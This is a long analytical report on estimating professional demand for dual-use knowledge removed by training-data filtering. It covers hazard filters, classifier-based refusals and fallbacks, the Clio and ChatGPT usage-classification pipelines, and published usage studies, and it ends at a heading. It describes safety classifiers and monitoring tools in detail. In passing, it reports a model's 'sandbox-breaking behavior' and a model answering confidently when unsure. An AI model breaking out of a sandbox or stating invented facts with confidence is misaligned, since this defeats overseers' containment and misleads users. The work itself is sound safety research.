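# Estimating Professional Demand for Dual-Use Knowledge from Privacy-Preserving AI Usage Data

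## What is to be measured, and why usage records might show it

Hazard filtering removes documents with dangerous content from an AI model's training data so that the model never learns what they contain. Developers hope this will lower the chance that the model helps somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. But filtering also makes the model less useful to toxicologists, virologists and computer-security staff, who need some of the same knowledge for protective work. A developer deciding whether to filter would therefore like to know how often these professionals ask a chat model for help and get a poor answer because the knowledge is missing.

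Chat services hold records that might be used to estimate professional demand. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio (now Anthropic Insights) turn stored conversations into counts by topic, which analysts can study without reading the conversations. A usage record contains both the question and the answer, while a survey would depend on professionals remembering what they asked and how well the answers served them. However, a record reflects the model that gave the answers, and the best-documented filtering has been in models that nobody chats with.

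### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge can be used both to protect people and to cause serious harm. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A model that knew nothing about how such toxins act would be of little use to either a poisoner or a toxicologist looking for an antidote. The same problem arises in virology, where makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to stop.

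In computer security, program owners and intruders both need to know how to find flaws in software, the owners to repair them and the intruders to break in. Defenders often work from source code, the text that programmers write, while outsiders may have only the compiled binary, the version that a machine runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the model may search source code for vulnerabilities, but that safeguards block the same search in binaries, which attackers use more. This rule separates defenders from attackers only roughly, because security staff who examine malware or an outside supplier's product seldom have the source code.

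*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on training models with hazardous text, suggests that any line between hazardous and benign knowledge in these fields will be rough, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Neither a keyword rule nor removing a whole region of what a model has learned will separate them. The paper proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data, with a special marker before each, instead of filtering them out. Filtering probably also removes some of the knowledge professionals use.

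### How hazard filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) described a filter for training data in unusual detail, then trained models from scratch to see what it did. They used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on topics close to biological threats, then searched every document in the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up 91.58% of the main training set, were kept without further review. The strict rule removed all the others. The looser rule sent them to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 documents to tell threat-related biology from other text, and removed only those that scored above a threshold.

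The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The first 500 billion came from the main training set and the last 50 billion from a smaller set of more specialised text. The strict rule removed 8.42% of documents from the main set and 9.36% from the specialised one. The looser rule removed 4.96% of the specialised set, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the word list caught. Much of that cleared material is presumably ordinary biology that a professional would want in a model's training data, and a developer who filters by word list alone discards it.

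O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that are close to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the options side by side. They also resisted attempts to teach the knowledge back through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Their general abilities showed no decline.

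That last result is less reassuring for working virologists than it sounds. The researchers checked for damage to benign biology with high-school and college questions, and they left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. This choice makes sense if the aim is to show that a filter spares everything outside its target. But the test does not show how much professional knowledge lies inside the target, which is what matters to toxicologists and virologists.

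However, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, when each question came with the relevant abstract. A toxicologist who pastes in a paper, or whose chat model can search the web, may never notice that the model learned nothing about the subject in training.

The size of the gap in a model's knowledge depends on the filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment at Anthropic that filtered documents using a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, against 25% for guessing, so the model lost a third of its margin over chance. Performance on harmless tests did not drop significantly at that setting, but more aggressive filtering did damage, mainly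 to ordinary chemistry and biology. An estimate of professional demand therefore needs a stated assumption about how aggressive the filtering is.

### Which released models have gaps

Developers of general-purpose models say little about their filters. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge using filters it had already built for GPT-4o. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, so at least one widely used chat model was built with some filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers mention filtering, including Anthropic in its documentation for Claude Opus 4, but none states precisely what the filter removed, how much, or how well it worked.

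Biological models come with clearer statements of what was left out of their training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, with versions of 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) as excluded from Evo 2's training data. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

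Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect of such exclusions by training matched pairs of protein models, one with viral data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than 80 dollars of computing time. A virologist with the data and the skill to train a model could do this in a day or so.

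These biological models show that a filter can remove close to what its makers intend, but they provide no evidence of how often anyone needs what it removes. Their users enter DNA or protein sequences instead of asking questions, and people who download a model run it on their own machines, so no developer has records of that use.

### What deployed chat models do instead

The Claude models in service in late 2026 control dual-use knowledge mainly at the moment of use. The model may decline a request that it could answer (a refusal), or a separate classifier may block the exchange. Anthropic says the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 include classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and intervene on a narrow class of weapons-related content. Opus 5 also has real-time classifiers, and Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections.

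A fallback is milder: the classifier redirects the request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. Claude Fable 5 works this way. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. By November, Pogorelec (2026) had reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. The August drop came from the new rules rather than an equal fall in biologists' needs, so a count of fallbacks depends on the classifier's settings at least as much as on demand.

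The way Anthropic sells these models is the best evidence that they have the knowledge and withhold it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Removing a classifier would not help a vetted laboratory if the underlying model lacked the knowledge. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy the leading developers are converging on.

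It is sometimes unclear whether a model gives a weak answer because documents were removed from its training data. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 comes close to the stronger Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities but lags well behind at turning them into working attacks, and that Anthropic avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. A penetration tester (someone whom a company pays to attack its own systems) might get a weak answer for that reason, even if no documents had been removed. Outsiders also cannot be sure that nothing was removed from a deployed model's training data. The Opus 5 system card lists "deduplication and classification" among its data-cleaning methods but does not explain what the classification was for.

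Usage records can show different things depending on whether hazardous material was filtered out of the chat model's training data. If it wasn't, the records can show how many professionals ask for dual-use knowledge, but they cannot contain failures caused by a filter. An analyst has to predict those failures, for instance by replay, which means running the past queries through a second model trained on filtered data and comparing the answers. If the material was filtered out, the records include the failures, but an analyst has to distinguish them from refusals, fallbacks and ordinary mistakes.

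### The target quantity

What a developer wants to know is the number of conversations in which a legitimate professional met a knowledge gap: a failure to answer well because the needed knowledge is missing from the model, and not because the model declined or a classifier blocked it. Call that number $G$. It is a product of five factors:

$$G = N \times s_{\text{field}} \times s_{\text{prof}} \times s_{\text{need}} \times s_{\text{gap}}$$

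$N$ is the number of conversations, and $s_{\text{field}}$ is the share of them in the field, say toxicology. Within that field, $s_{\text{prof}}$ is the share of conversations that come from legitimate professionals. $s_{\text{need}}$ is the share of those professionals' conversations that require knowledge the filter removes, and $s_{\text{gap}}$ is the share of these that fail because that knowledge is missing.

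An invented example gives the formula some numbers. Suppose that an analyst samples 1,000,000 conversations with a filtered chat model.

| Conversations (all figures invented) | Count | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1,000,000 | |
| From professional toxicologists | 200 | 0.02% |
| Needing the removed knowledge | 60 | 30% |
| Failing for lack of it | 30 | 50% |

The 0.02% combines field and profession because the example does not say how many other people asked about toxicology. The product is 30 gaps per million conversations, or 15% of the toxicologists' conversations. In this invented case, a developer looking at total traffic would call the problem negligible, but a toxicologist who got a bad answer about one time in seven would probably stop using the model.

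The number of conversations matters because even a tiny share of the conversations on a large service represents many people's work. At the invented rate, 100 million conversations would contain 3,000 gaps.

The field share is an upper bound on how much usage a filter could disrupt. It includes students, novelists and parents whose child has swallowed a berry. A filter may hinder them too, but most of them do not need specialist knowledge, and counting them all as professionals would greatly inflate the estimate of professional demand.

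Profession should be a separate factor because a developer can make exceptions for professionals. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They add that the developer could build the second model by teaching the dual-use content back to the first fairly efficiently, without training from scratch. This option strengthens the case for filtering the public model if legitimate need comes mostly from people the developer can verify, but it helps less if the need comes from hospital staff and small firms that will never apply for access.

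Whether a conversation needs the removed knowledge depends on the filter as well as the user. Much of what specialists ask for is not specialist knowledge. *Knowledge database development by large language models for countermeasures against viruses* (2026), which drew on Los Alamos National Laboratory's computing resources and also covered marine toxins, used chat models to write the code for curating and checking its data. Such a request comes from a legitimate professional and falls within the field, but a filtered model might still handle it well. The strict word-list rule in *Deep Ignorance* would also produce a larger need share than the classifier would for the same users and questions. An analyst therefore has to choose the filter before counting, ideally with a list of the topics it removes.

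The gap share distinguishes needing the knowledge from failing without it. It could be well below 100%, because a partial filter leaves some knowledge behind and because users can supply the missing text themselves. Very large models might also infer some of the removed knowledge from related material. Published results so far suggest the opposite trend. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and they cite similar results for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Leading chat models are probably far larger, so whether they can infer the removed knowledge is the hardest factor to settle without a direct test.

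Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in one changes the estimate by the same proportion. If mislabelling raised the hypothetical count of toxicologists from 200 to 400, and the later shares stayed the same, the estimate would double to 60.

### Why a frequency is not yet a cost

The number of gaps doesn't measure how much users lost because of them. Thirty gaps could be thirty people who each spent five minutes finding a figure in a handbook, or they could include a doctor with a poisoned patient and no time to look. To estimate the loss, a developer would have to know, for each gap, how much a good answer was worth and how good the next-best source was. The open-book result in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the loss is often small where the literature is easy to find and the user knows what to look for. It would be larger for knowledge that is scattered or that a user does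 not know to ask for.

How a model fails also matters. A toxicologist who is told that the model does not know a dose can look it up in a handbook, but one who is given a plausible invented dose may not check it. Anthropic's testers found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently when it was unsure. Those cases did not concern filtered knowledge in particular, but they make it unsafe to assume that users will be able to tell when a model lacks knowledge.

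The number of conversations also doesn't show how many people were involved. The hypothetical 30 could come from thirty toxicologists with one bad experience each, or from a single laboratory that kept trying. Usage records also leave out the benefit of a filter, because attacks that never happen produce no conversations to count.

Knowing how often gaps occur can still settle some practical questions before anyone has estimated how much harm a failure does. If gaps are rare and confined to a few recognisable kinds of work, a developer could keep the filter and serve those users separately, either with a fuller model or, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, by giving the filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. If gaps are common and spread over many occupations, the developer would have to give separate access to so many people that much of the filter's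 protection would be lost.

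## How analysis tools turn conversations into counts

To estimate $G$, an analyst has to sort a very large number of conversations without reading them. Developers have published two methods, both of which use a language model to read the conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, the model summarises each conversation and software then groups similar summaries, so the categories come from the data. The economists who studied ChatGPT's users for OpenAI instead had the model choose from lists of categories fixed in advance. The choice of method matters a good deal when counting members of a rare profession, such as toxicologists.

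### One conversation through Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published the design of Clio, including the wording of its prompts. An invented conversation can illustrate what each stage does. A hospital toxicologist names her hospital and asks how quickly a certain snake toxin acts on nerve endings, and whether antivenom would still help a patient bitten six hours ago. The model, whose developer filtered its training data, answers the antivenom question well but gets the toxin's action wrong. She then asks it to draft a note for the ward.

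Her conversation first has to get into the sample. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, which gives each one the same chance of selection. For others, they drew the model's replies at random and then kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. $G$ is a number of conversations, so the first method suits it better. If toxicologists tend to have longer conversations than other people, the second method would overstate their share.

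Clio then answers one or more questions, called facets, about each conversation. Software computes some of the answers directly, such as the number of turns, and a language model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) supplies the rest. For open-ended facets, the model is instructed to write at most two sentences and to leave out names and other identifying details. If the facet is the user's task, the model might write that the task is to explain how a snake toxin affects nerves and whether late antivenom helps. This summary leaves out the hospital's name, the note for the ward, the fact that the user was a toxicologist, and the fact that part of the answer was wrong. The clustering stages use only these summaries, so an analyst who wants to study profession or failure has to include them as separate facets at this stage.

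Next, a smaller model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings have nearby positions. The snake toxin summary would be close to others about antivenom doses, dogs bitten by adders and exam questions on neurotoxins. If a pharmacology student asked the same question, the summary of that conversation would have almost the same position, because the position depends only on the summary.

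An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this total small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of summary $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Every point has to join a cluster and the number of centres is fixed, so a rare topic tends to get its own centre only if that lowers the total by more than splitting a large group would. The 200 toxicologists' conversations in the invented million contribute very little to the total, so many of them would probably be assigned to a larger cluster nearby.

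Tamkin and colleagues adjust $k$ to the sample size but do not publish its value, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. They also found that kinds of conversation blend into one another instead of forming separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The toxicologist's conversation might belong to a cluster called "Explain snakebite effects and antivenom treatment", along with conversations from hikers, vets, students and a crime novelist.

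A large sample produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in levels. The model works through batches of about 40 clusters, proposes broader names, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to one parent and renames the parents to fit what they contain. The upper levels are too general to help much in counting specialists. In Tamkin and colleagues' example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share, a question about metaphysics and one about graphics-chip usage ended up in the same top-level category, which covered explaining concepts and solving problems "across diverse fields". The snakebite cluster would probably be grouped under a category like general health advice.

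Clio applies four layers of privacy protection during these stages. The model leaves out identifying details when it summarises a conversation, and Clio discards any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of accounts or conversations. The prompt for naming clusters also includes an instruction to omit private information. Finally, a model checks every name and description, and Clio removes the clusters that still reveal something private. An analyst receives the names, descriptions and conversation counts of the remaining clusters, along with counts for other facets such as language.

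### What the accuracy figures cover

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover a known distribution of topics. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude generate narrower topics, opening messages and whole conversations within each. This produced 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, against 5% for random guessing.

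This is good evidence that Clio can measure broad, common topics, but much weaker evidence about toxicologists. Each test category made up 5% of the data on average, which is 250 times the hypothetical share of toxicologists. The scoring also didn't penalize clusters that mixed two specialities from the same broad category. And the model-written test conversations are probably tidier than real ones.

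In a second test, on 19,488 synthetic conversations about 18 unsavoury subjects such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably made both the test conversations and the sorting worse. Professional questions about toxins or malware may resemble this set more than the ordinary one, so 84% is perhaps the better estimate of how accurately Clio would sort them.

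The researchers also reviewed real conversations by hand, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that, in long conversations with several topics, the model left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones, which could exaggerate the share of traffic about dual-use subjects. The researchers then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

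These figures apply only to facets about a conversation's topic, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The 2024 work did not validate facets that require judging the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. This is a serious limitation here because $s_{\text{gap}}$ depends on a judgement of the model's behaviour. A user's profession isn't a topic either, so an analyst would have to measure the accuracy of both facets from scratch.

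Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Of that, $45.00 was for the small model to read every conversation and answer one facet, $3.75 was for naming the clusters, and $0.06 was for the hierarchy. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation and 100 conversations per cluster. On the same assumptions, the invented sample of a million conversations would cost about $488, plus about $450 for each further open-ended facet. Conversations containing long documents would cost more, roughly in proportion to their length, but a developer could still afford a sample far larger than a million.

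### Why the size of a cluster is a poor estimate

Anthropic advises outside researchers using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) not to treat a cluster's count as the number of people who ask about its topic. This advice would apply to the snakebite cluster if it survived the privacy checks.

Cluster sizes vary from run to run, even on the same data. Small differences in how Claude phrases its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and a minor topic may share a cluster with unrelated activities. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters mix topics. Questions about antivenom might form their own cluster in one run and be divided between first aid and pharmacology in the next, which would change the antivenom count a lot even though the conversations were identical.

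Each conversation also goes into a single cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai spanned several topics. The hypothetical toxicologist asked about a toxin and then for a note for the ward. If the summary had focused on the note, her conversation would have joined a cluster about drafting medical documents, and the toxin question would not have been counted. Specialists' questions may commonly be missed this way, because specialists often need one technical fact during a longer task.

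The wording of a facet can also create spurious findings. If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when there is little evidence. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running and prefers to sit still. A facet about what knowledge the model lacked would have the same fault. Claude would find gaps in conversations that went well, and the clusters would make a training-data filter look far more damaging than it was.

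Anthropic recommends giving such facets an explicit "nothing notable" option, or applying them only to conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. In a pilot with outside researchers, it withheld all of one team's results for a facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Cluster names also tend to sound alarming. The naming prompt encourages clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, which suits a tool that Anthropic also uses to look for abuse. But Anthropic warns that the tool may label ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". A cluster of antivenom questions could similarly get a name about lethal toxins. An analyst who used the names to separate professionals from suspicious users would then wrongly exclude some toxicologists.

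To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends categorical classifiers, which sort conversations into categories the analyst defined beforehand. It suggests then using open-ended clusters to find out what each category contains.

### How fixed categories work

The largest published example of this approach is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard used automatic classifiers to study consumer use of ChatGPT. HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million. The paper's abstract reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. An analyst can measure a trend like that only if the definition of "work" stays the same from month to month.

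OpenAI now publishes a regular data series that uses the study's classifiers, and *Download data and methodology* describes the process. An internal tool removes personal details from each sampled message and unlinks it from the user's account. The model gpt-5-mini then reads the message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and picks a label from a list. Software counts the labels, and no researcher reads the messages.

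The labels come from short prompts, which OpenAI has published in full. One sorts messages by whether they are likely to be part of somebody's work, and allows only the answers 1 and 0. It gives a request to rewrite an HR complaint as an example of work and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. Another prompt separates messages that seek information, tell the model to do something, or express a view or feeling. A third sorts messages into 24 topics, which OpenAI combines into seven groups for publication.

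The hypothetical toxicologist's question about the toxin would probably count as work, asking and a search for specific information. Her request for a ward note would count as work, doing and writing. Labelling each message separately therefore captures her change of subject better than assigning the whole conversation to a single cluster. However, the classifier cuts each message at 5,000 characters, so if she had pasted in a research paper, only the first page or two would have been processed.

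Counting messages also changes what a share means. The 2025 study took one random message from each conversation in its sample, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. The public series samples messages uniformly, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI notes that the shares differ somewhat as a result. An analyst who wants $G$ could use the same classifiers but would have to apply them to whole conversations or combine the message labels within each conversation.

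None of the 24 topics is toxicology, so the published series cannot show how many toxicologists use ChatGPT. The sample is also too small, because OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month and only about 20 of those would come from toxicologists at the invented rate. For the United States, OpenAI also classifies messages by work activity, using a standard government list. However, it groups rare activities under "Other", which is likely to include specialised work. A developer could fix these problems by writing a different classification question and drawing a larger sample.

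The main advantage of fixed categories is that their definitions stay the same over time. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. If a developer had a toxicology category in a similar series, it could compare the months before and after it introduced a filtered model. With open-ended clusters, it could not easily tell whether the toxicologists had left or the cluster boundaries had moved.

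A classifier with fixed categories can still mislabel conversations. In a commentary, Thoughtful Technologist criticises the ChatGPT study for validating its classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and adds that the human annotators often disagreed. At the invented rate, a sample of 149 would almost certainly contain no toxicologists, so a developer would need to build a test set with enough of them.

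A fixed list can force the model to give an answer, just as an open-ended facet can. The topic prompt includes "other" and "unclear", but the prompt about work has no such option, so the model has to guess when a message gives no clue. For example, a question about snake venom that doesn't mention a job could come from someone in a poisons unit or someone who has just watched a documentary.

### Rare topics and the choice of method

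Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is very consequential, and that it cannot prove a pattern is absent. Clio finds patterns that many conversations share. Its clustering may group unusual topics badly, a broad label can hide a small subtopic, and the minimum-size threshold removes small clusters. An analyst who ran Clio on the invented million conversations and found no toxicology cluster would have learned almost nothing about whether toxicologists were using the model.

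Clio has a screener that can reduce this problem. Before clustering, it can answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation and keep only those for which the answer is yes. Before the 2024 elections in the United States, Anthropic used this method to cluster only conversations related, even loosely, to American politics or voting. With a toxicology screener, nearly all of the data would concern toxicology instead of a tiny fraction, so the clusters could separate snakebites from overdoses and workplace exposures. But screening cannot add conversations. In the invented example, only 60 conversations need the removed knowledge and only 30 fail, and those groups would still have to meet the threshold.

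The best method for estimating $G$ is therefore to ask fixed questions and count the answers. Developers wouldn't need a new tool, because Anthropic Insights already tallies the answers to multiple-choice facets without clustering them. The first question would pick out the conversations in the field. Further questions, each with a "cannot tell" option, would cover the user's profession, whether the removed knowledge was needed, and why any failure occurred. With a separate yes-or-no question for each field, a conversation could also count under toxicology even if most of it was about something else.

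Clusters would still help in writing those questions, because nobody can list in advance everything that toxicologists ask a chat model. Tamkin and colleagues used clusters to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each cluster, they compared the classifiers' flags with a separate rating of how concerning each conversation was. They found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging programming questions close to computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. An analyst listing likely errors in advance might have included the security questions but would probably have missed the monster statistics.

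Even with fixed questions, the analyst has to correct the counts for the classifier's mistakes, which can outnumber the true members of such a rare group. The sample also has to be large. Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each team in its 2026 pilot. At the invented rates, a sample of that size would contain about 50 conversations from toxicologists and seven or eight knowledge gaps, so a few more or fewer gaps would change the estimate a lot.

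A developer could afford to draw a larger sample. Screening produces a yes-or-no answer, which is shorter than a summary, so under Tamkin and colleagues' assumptions about prices and lengths, it would cost about $330 for a million conversations and $33,000 for 100 million. The larger sample would contain 3,000 of the invented gaps, enough to compare one kind of toxicology work with another.

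## What published usage studies reveal about these professions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published studies of how people use their models at work, the largest covering nearly 15 million interactions. There appears to be no published count of conversations from virologists, toxicologists or computer-security staff. The nearest figures cover research-level science as a whole, or conversations that resemble an occupation's tasks, regardless of the user's job. A few smaller studies follow users the developer knows are scientists. These sources give a rough idea of how rare specialist conversations are and how many of them might need the removed knowledge.

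### Research-level science on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) comes closest to measuring specialist demand. OpenAI analysed a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2025 and estimated that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics grew from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million over the year. By January 2026, about 1.3 million people were discussing these topics each week, so each sent six or seven messages a week on average.

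OpenAI counted a message as advanced if it was oriented towards research and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently. The hypothetical toxicologist's question about snake venom might need that expertise but not count as research-oriented, because she wants to treat a patient. A security analyst's question about a suspicious file on a company laptop could be excluded for the same reason. The definition also includes questions that no hazard filter would affect, such as a doctoral student's question about black holes.

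OpenAI also breaks the use down by discipline. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner*, computer science, data science and AI came first, and computational chemistry and particle physics were among the common subfields. Axios lists the topics covered as mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, but not medicine, where many toxicologists work. A figure for virology would include everyone who asked about it at that level, whether or not they were virologists.

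To see how rare such messages are, one can compare them with ChatGPT's total traffic. Chatterji and colleagues put this at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, from 700 million users:

$$\frac{8.4 \text{ million}}{18 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00047 \approx 0.05\%$$

The 8.4 million science messages are about 0.05% of the 18 billion total, or 470 in every million. The science count comes from the end of 2025, but the total comes from the middle of the year. With the 5.7 million science messages from the start of the year, the share would be about 0.03%. Total traffic probably grew after July, which would make the true share at the end of the year lower than 0.05%. The two counts may also cover different plans. OpenAI says the study behind the 18 billion covers only consumer plans, but it does not say whether its science count has the same limit.

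Newer figures don't make the comparison any easier. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* repeated the 8.4 million and 1.3 million figures unchanged, and in August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users. It seems more likely that OpenAI reused an old estimate than that scientific use did not change. The public data don't support an estimate much more precise than "a few hundredths of one per cent".

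In the invented example, 200 conversations per million come from toxicologists, and 60 of those need the removed knowledge. If messages and conversations are roughly comparable, those 60 would equal 13% of all research-level science on ChatGPT. This seems high for one small profession, so the real rate on a general-purpose service is probably lower, at least for toxicologists who do research. But the 0.05% share for research-level science is not a strict upper limit, because it excludes non-research questions from hospitals and security teams.

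Even if virology made up only 1% of advanced science messages (an invented figure), ChatGPT would receive 84,000 virology messages a week, or about five in every million messages. A developer could easily study that many messages if it could find them.

OpenAI also reports that people who ask advanced science questions send about 3.5 times as many messages as the baseline. If the baseline is the average user, who sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, they send about 90 a week. Only six or seven of those, roughly 7%, are on advanced topics. Even people with research-level questions seem to use ChatGPT mostly for other things, so virologists would send far more messages in total than a filter could affect.

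### Work tasks in Claude and Gemini

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that match Claude conversations to work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In the January 2026 report, conversations matched more than 3,000 distinct tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations. The rest averaged about 0.025% each, or 250 conversations in a million. The invented group of toxicologists would be about the size of one of these average tasks. Most tasks are probably smaller than average, though, because use is very uneven.

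In *Learning curves*, the Index report of March 2026, Anthropic analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai and its API, collected from February 5 to 12. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. This group includes both security work and ordinary programming, and the report's main findings do not separate the two. An appendix gives shares for the other job categories, but these are so broad that they group virologists with many other kinds of scientist.

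The downloadable data are more detailed, with a value for each O*NET task and for clusters of requests at three levels of detail, according to documentation reposted by Baselight. Anthropic's data repository, *EconomicIndex* (2025), has included cluster-level data since at least March 2025. A researcher could therefore add up the shares for all the tasks that O*NET assigns to security analysts. The total would include students practising those tasks and would miss security analysts who asked for help with something else.

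A mid-2026 release of the Index shows how large this mismatch can be. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of the respondents' sessions. People in computing jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, close to computing tasks' share of Claude usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than management. Managers may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which would explain some of the difference. Estimating the number of managers from management tasks would underestimate it by a factor of nearly six.

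Health questions are even harder to connect to a profession, because so many come from patients and their families. Anthropic found that medical questions were among the topics that became more common outside the working week, while business correspondence and slide decks became less common. People also ask Google's AI products about health far more often than they deal with it in daily life, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life*.

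If toxicology questions dropped at weekends by about as much as business correspondence does, that would suggest that most of them came from people at work. The test would be weaker for questions from hospital staff, because hospitals treat poisonings every day.

Anthropic's data also show why a developer should count conversations rather than the amount of text. Work conversations that match pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens as those that match statistical assistants' tasks, so they would barely count in a measure based on text volume. Many of the pharmacists' conversations are presumably short factual questions. A user who asks one without pasting in any material relies on what the model learned in training, so a filter could affect these conversations more than long ones about a spreadsheet.

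Google's equivalent of the Index is the AI & Economy ATLAS. Its first edition covers 14,653,926 interactions from April 6 to 19, 2026 with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode in Google Search, according to PPC Land. Google matched them to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks. Human Progress reports that more than 86% took place outside work, which leaves about 2 million work interactions, or 500 per task on average. At the invented rate, the whole sample would contain about 2,900 interactions with toxicologists. That is enough to study them, but the published results describe broad patterns across the economy.

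Small occupations are also more likely to be missing from this kind of data. TechInformed reports that Google recorded Gemini activity in 68% of detailed occupations, which account for just over 88% of US employment. The remaining 32% share less than 12% of employment, so on average they have less than a third as many workers as the occupations with recorded use. Some are probably manual jobs with little use for a chat model, but others may be too small to show up. If toxicologists were missing from the ATLAS, some of them might still have used Gemini.

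### Studies that start with scientists

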